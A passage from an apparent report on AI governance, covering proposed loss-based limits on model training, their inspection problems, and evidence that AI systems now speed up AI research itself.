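Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss. Unlike a cap on FLOP, such a limit would not loosen as pretraining methods improved. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss also works only for models that inspectors can test. A non-party is unlikely to hand over a secret model for testing, but satellites can sometimes find its chips.

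### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do some of the research. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, merged code that took very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier.

Automated researchers can probably do most where they can measure whether a method worked, as they often can in research that makes models more capable. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like something automated researchers could find by changing the data, training a model and testing it. In Patel and Han's experiment, improvements in training data helped small training runs more than other improvements did.

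Davidson estimates in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of chips for experiments, though he thinks such a shortage could still come. Epoch AI argues in a July report that the need to divide up work and combine the results would also limit research, even with millions of automated researchers.

As AI does more of the research, human experts become less important and chips more so. A government with few experienced researchers could make up for the shortage if it had a capable model and enough chips to run thousands of copies. Leading companies can run more copies than anyone else, which helps them stay ahead. But a hidden project could also use automated researchers, which travel bans and job offers would not slow down, to improve its methods until its existing chips were enough to cross a fixed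 limit.
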